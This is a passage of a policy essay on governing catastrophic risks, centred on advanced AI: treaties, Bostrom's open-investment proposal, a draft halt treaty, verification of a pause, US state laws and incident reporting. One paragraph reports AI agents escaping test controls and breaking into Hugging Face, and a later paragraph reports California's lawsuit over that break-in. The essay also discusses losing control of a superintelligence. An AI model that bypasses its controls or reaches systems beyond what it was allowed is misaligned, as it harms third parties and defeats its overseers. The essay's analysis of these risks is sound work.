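| Limit climate change | 1992, UN climate convention | 1997, Kyoto; 2015, Paris | Emissions at a record high after 33 years |
| Prepare for pandemics | 2021, decision to negotiate | 2025, agreement on a main text | Not in force after nearly 5 years |

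This pace is just fast enough for dangers that grow slowly, but it would be too slow for a new weapon that anybody could build, as Bostrom's argument about timing shows. The table does not prove that a world government would be faster, since national governments with full legal authority also took decades to act on lead in petrol and on tobacco.

Waiting for the last moment is risky even when the danger builds up gradually. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, Maggi and Staiger (2022) ask whether the world can expect a last-minute solution to climate change. Their model includes the harm that countries do to each other and to later generations. Today's governments could agree to stop harming each other and still leave much of the harm to later generations, so delay might suit them all.

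Barrett observes that states could enforce agreements better if they gave up some sovereignty, but that in the past they have been unwilling to do so until they had suffered a catastrophe. The United Nations and the first European communities, for example, both followed the Second World War. If he is right, states may create institutions strong enough to prevent an existential catastrophe only after a terrible but survivable disaster, and they should not count on having that warning.

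The pattern has exceptions. In 1995 the members of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted binding judgments in their disputes, and in 1999 eleven European countries gave up control of their own currencies. No catastrophe had just forced either decision. But these countries expected to grow richer, and the commitments did not always last. Since 2019 the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges.

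Covid-19 is a different kind of exception, because it was a disaster and states gave up almost no sovereignty in response. Perhaps it was not bad enough, or perhaps catastrophes produce stronger institutions only when they leave victors powerful enough to design them, as the Allies were in 1945.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example of states acting before a disaster. When governments signed it, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet established that CFCs were the cause. Countries accepted costs and trade restrictions largely because of a forecast, and they tightened the limits as the evidence improved. They gave up very little sovereignty, and the industry they had to regulate was fairly small, with substitutes within reach.

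## At what level should advanced AI be governed?

Advanced AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but governments and investors expect enormous gains from it, and there is no substitute. Some researchers fear that a company will build a superintelligence, a system substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and permanently lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In the survey, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task.

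### Few builders, many copies

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

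For now, preventing a premature superintelligence therefore depends on mutual restraint among a handful of companies that answer to two governments. That is a much smaller group than the 190 states whose laboratories might leak a pathogen.

Misuse of existing models is a different problem, because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. One careless developer is enough to undo everyone else's precautions. The lag still has some value, because a model that can exploit software flaws can also find and repair them. Defenders with the strongest models therefore have a few months' start, provided that people install the repairs.

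Harm from either source can easily cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes cases in which models escaped the limits of a test and affected real computer systems. In one case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In others, Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly and left its models connected to outside systems. No human attacker was involved. A model with internet access can reach a foreign computer as easily as a domestic one.

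Of the six questions for matching a risk to a level of government, the one about who can cause the harm has the least stable answer here. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and $400,000 in five, even if chips got no cheaper. The group that has to exercise restraint would grow accordingly:

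| Who can build a dangerous system | What governance would have to reach |
| --- | --- |
| A few companies in two countries | Those companies, through their own governments |
| Dozens of companies and states | Nearly every state with large data centres |
| Anyone with a few ordinary computers | Every computer owner, unless good defences exist |

The bottom row is Bostrom's "easy nukes" case. People who fear both the weapon and the surveillance needed to control it have a strong reason to want an agreement while the top row still applies.

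### The case for and against a central body

The debate over whether one international organisation should govern AI goes back to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which looks for lessons in the history of other international institutions. The paper treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization governs most trade, while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment.

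A central body has more political power than several separate agencies, and it can stop agencies from working against each other. The ozone treaty, for example, worked against efforts to limit climate change by encouraging a replacement for CFCs that turned out to be a potent greenhouse gas. A central body is also cheaper to take part in than a dozen agencies, whose meetings small countries and charities could not afford to attend. Those agencies would also all have to hire from the same small pool of AI specialists.

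A powerful body in one field can make it harder to solve problems in another. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the rules of the WTO, Cihon and colleagues' main example of political power. Yet the Montreal Protocol depended on trade restrictions, which its negotiators had agreed on before the WTO existed.

Central bodies are also slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect agreement on AI to be especially slow because a few states have most of the stake in it and companies know far more than governments do. Once a central body exists, it may adapt badly, and lobbyists need to influence only one institution. They add that a scattered system also favours powerful actors, because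 only they can send representatives everywhere. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concludes that the details of a central body's design matter most, and that being locked into a bad one could be worse than having none. For now, it recommends watching whether the existing patchwork of institutions organises itself.

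Six years later, it has done so only in part. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and several governments' AI institutes now test models together. The European Union has gone further and has imposed binding duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But more than one body could become the centre of global AI governance. In July 2026, a new UN scientific panel published its first report, and the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither the UN nor the new organization can order a company to stop a training run, and if they develop different rules, governments will be able to choose whichever suit them.

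### Shares in place of a world project

Bostrom's vulnerable world argument greatly strengthened the case for global governance, but his proposal for AI is more modest. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) considers who should own and control the projects that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Bostrom suggests that one or more companies build it under rules set by the government of the country where they are based, and that people and governments all over the world be allowed to buy shares in them.

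In his fullest example, a single American company sells shares to anyone, including rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent per country. The US government can block unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company. To make that promise believable, the company could place data centres abroad. It could even give several countries digital keys, so that its American data centres would stop if enough of those countries withheld approval. There could also be several such companies, which would be close to the present situation.

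Bostrom compares this with three historical models. The entries below follow his assessment:

| Model | Who owns the project | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | One government | Excludes every other country and encourages rivals to race |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Several governments jointly | Slow to set up, and hard to keep secure with staff from many countries |
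| Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded by treaty | Governments, with votes based on investment and use | Could not prevent rivals, such as the Soviet Union's Intersputnik |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | The rich own most of it, and the host government might still seize it |

A project run by the United Nations would be more inclusive than any of these, but Bostrom doubts it could happen. The companies and governments that now hold power would lose out. A treaty could take many years, and the resulting project might be too slow to compete with existing companies. It would also have to protect dangerous secrets while employing people from nearly 200 countries.

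Bostrom argues that selling shares to the world's investors would be fairer than a democratic project in one country, because ownership would be less unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Bostrom puts the figure for ownership of the world's shares at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For an American national project, he generously assumes that every American has an equal stake and everybody else has none. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

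The comparison shows that public ownership need not be more representative, but it does not settle the matter, because the American project sets a low standard. If the United States and China each owned half of a project, and every citizen had an equal part of their country's half, the coefficient would be about 0.85, which is better than the stock market's. Control can also be distributed differently from profit. Bostrom's example includes a class of founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1 per cent of the company's shares and the rest had one vote each, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders might understandably prefer to keep control.

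### What critics say about open investment

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the criticisms into three groups: the model won't work, it won't do enough, and it will have bad side effects.

The first group of objections concerns trust. Chinese law gives foreign investors weak protection, and even if the United States promised not to seize a company, it might break that promise in a national emergency. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable. But he recommends the model largely because it is realistic, which weakens this reply.

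On the second point, he accepts that the model does little by itself against an AI that tries to take over. But he told readers of the version posted on LessWrong that the model gives two chances to stop a dangerous system, because either the company or the host government can block its release. If each wrongly approves a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time, and they judge independently, both do so only 4 per cent of the time. With three competing companies, the chance that at least one approves such a system is 49 per cent. The government then becomes the main safeguard, but it adds very little if it relies on the companies' own tests.

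The third criticism is moral. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, increased the risk to everybody. He says this is why he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom answers that society does not normally confiscate money from people who followed the rules of the time. He would allow higher taxes on enormous gains, as long as the rates stay well below 100 per cent.

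### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

The 2025 paper does not cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and at first seems hard to reconcile with it. In 2019, Bostrom suggested that a race to superintelligence might be a vulnerability that only global governance could remove. Under open investment, safety depends mainly on the host government, with international agreements "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible". He admits that a stake in an American company would not be enough to make rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them slightly less eager to race.

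The two arguments do not outright contradict each other. The earlier one was about what a vulnerable world would eventually need, and he conceded then that it might be prudent to start with partial measures. Open investment is a plan for a short period when a treaty is unlikely, and he says it could be combined with arms control. But it does not close the gap he identified in 2019. If two countries each host a company and neither trusts the other, widespread share ownership gives neither country the power to stop the race.

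Bostrom has also become more worried about enforcement. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that a strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere, and that the enforcers might move towards global totalitarianism. A loosely enforced ban would push the work into secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He is more hopeful about a brief suspension of large training runs by the United States and China, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

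That paper also contains a calculation that makes long delays look very costly. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a well-behaved superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The figure of 1,400 years comes from assuming that everyone would have a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Since the loss of future generations is most of what makes extinction different from other disasters, the calculation says little about how much existential risk is acceptable. It does explain why some people who take the danger seriously still oppose a ban lasting decades. Even on his own assumptions, short delays are often worthwhile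 when they make the system safer.

### A binding halt and the problem of cheating

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some models in use in 2025 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe.

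Computing power is worth controlling because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Coalition members would search for existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small secret cluster would make slow progress.

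That protection would disappear if research continued. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after five years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit such a ban would normally be a bad idea. They think it could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and reward whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something physical to look for, but predicts that AI will automate much of this research. A ban would be harder to check once the research no longer needed many people.

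If a country openly defied the treaty, the coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, its members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Like nuclear arms control, the draft ultimately relies on powerful states acting against a violator. That may work against a small country, but it could mean war with the United States or China, so the treaty has to make cheating unattractive to those two if it is to survive.

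*AI 2040*, published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a less severe alternative. Under its "Plan A", the two governments agree in 2029 to slow down, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. There would be no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the plan, explain that each country would regulate its own companies and all could check on the others. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors could trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 of every million chips, enough for a serious project if somebody could gather and power them in secret.

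Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests whether a voluntary pause of this kind could last. The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumes work will advance faster the later it starts. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to match the leader's AI. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six, and the leader would have only that long to discover the cheating and respond.

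A shorter response time requires more inspection, and each country will pay for inspection only up to what it gains from the pause. In Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile when the response time falls to 6.89 months:

| Conditions | How long the pause can last |
| --- | --- |
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
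| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan's inputs are assumptions, taken partly from the AI Futures Project itself, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the mechanism is convincing. A treaty that freezes what AI can do but lets the stock of chips grow becomes easier to cheat on every month. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them, which might mean a cheater would need a decade or more to succeed, but rejected the idea as too costly. Limiting the growth of the stock would be a compromise.

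Even with perfect inspection, the United States and China would have to agree on who stays ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features of Plan A that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 lends this objection some support. Gan also finds that rivals with equal computing power have less time to respond to cheating, so the more equal outcome would also be harder to police.

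Scher and colleagues also respond to the concern that a halt would require an oppressive authority. They expect the current race to concentrate power more, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and controllable, but if it is far away, a halt's monitoring would bring much less benefit.

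### What Beijing and Washington want

Neither America nor China has accepted a binding limit on AI. In July 2026, President Trump told reporters that America must be the leading power in AI and that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms control agreement in June. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who published a proposed treaty in conference proceedings in July, found no political will for it.

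China has publicly spoken more favourably of international rules. It hosted the signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

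These statements make talks slightly more plausible, but a country can adopt domestic safety standards and still race, and a warning in a party journal does not commit anyone to accepting inspectors. A government that is behind also has an interest in slowing the leader. The best test of either country's intentions would be whether it let the other's inspectors into a data centre, even on a small scale.

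### States, Congress and the courts

In the United States, much of the law directly addressing catastrophic risk from AI has come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which requires reports within 72 hours and was due to take effect in January 2027.

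California also forbids its cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI developers.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for legislation to override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override needs either Congress or the courts. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives but left the job of regulating to Congress.

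There is a reasonable argument for moving this power to a higher level of government. California has about half of one per cent of the world's people, and almost everyone a dangerous model could harm lives elsewhere, so by Oates's rule it is far too small. But under subsidiarity, power should move up only if the higher level would use it better, and the proposed ban would have removed state rules without putting national ones in their place. Despite its size, California also has an advantage, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there.

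California is now using that advantage. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. In early December the case was still too recent for a judgment. If California wins, developers everywhere will have a reason to contain their tests better, since many of them operate in the state.

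Lawsuits work only after something has gone wrong, and a court cannot compensate anyone for extinction, so they are more useful for near misses. One reader of Bostrom's paper recommended Robin Hanson's proposal that companies pay very large damages for accidents that came close to disaster, and be required to carry insurance to cover those damages. Such a rule would be meant for events like the July break-in.

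The numerical thresholds in these laws will also become outdated. If the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a company could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2025 with about 10²⁵ operations in 2027, and California's threshold would not cover the newer model. A national law or treaty with a fixed threshold would have the same problem, so whoever sets the threshold needs the power to lower it quickly.

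### Who would warn whom?

Sharing warnings is among the least demanding forms of international cooperation, since no country has to give up a technology or let another decide for it. Governments are poorly prepared even for that. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It counted how many had "relatively stable" arrangements for different tasks:

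| Task | Countries with stable arrangements, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting what AI systems can do once released | 5 |

Countries have been quicker to join international bodies than to build the channels those bodies would need in an emergency. Notification also requires both countries to be prepared. Only seven of the 24 countries are, so both sides are ready in just 21 of the 276 possible pairs, or about 8 per cent. The true share could be higher, since governments may have confidential channels that a survey of public documents would miss.

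The need for international coordination on AI incidents is probably growing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Greater press interest may explain part of the increase. The World Internet Conference recommends joint emergency exercises, like those the WHO runs for epidemics, and a common format for incident reports.

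Its assessment leaves out military AI, where a false alarm could be most dangerous and governments are least willing to explain an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, nine years before they agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.
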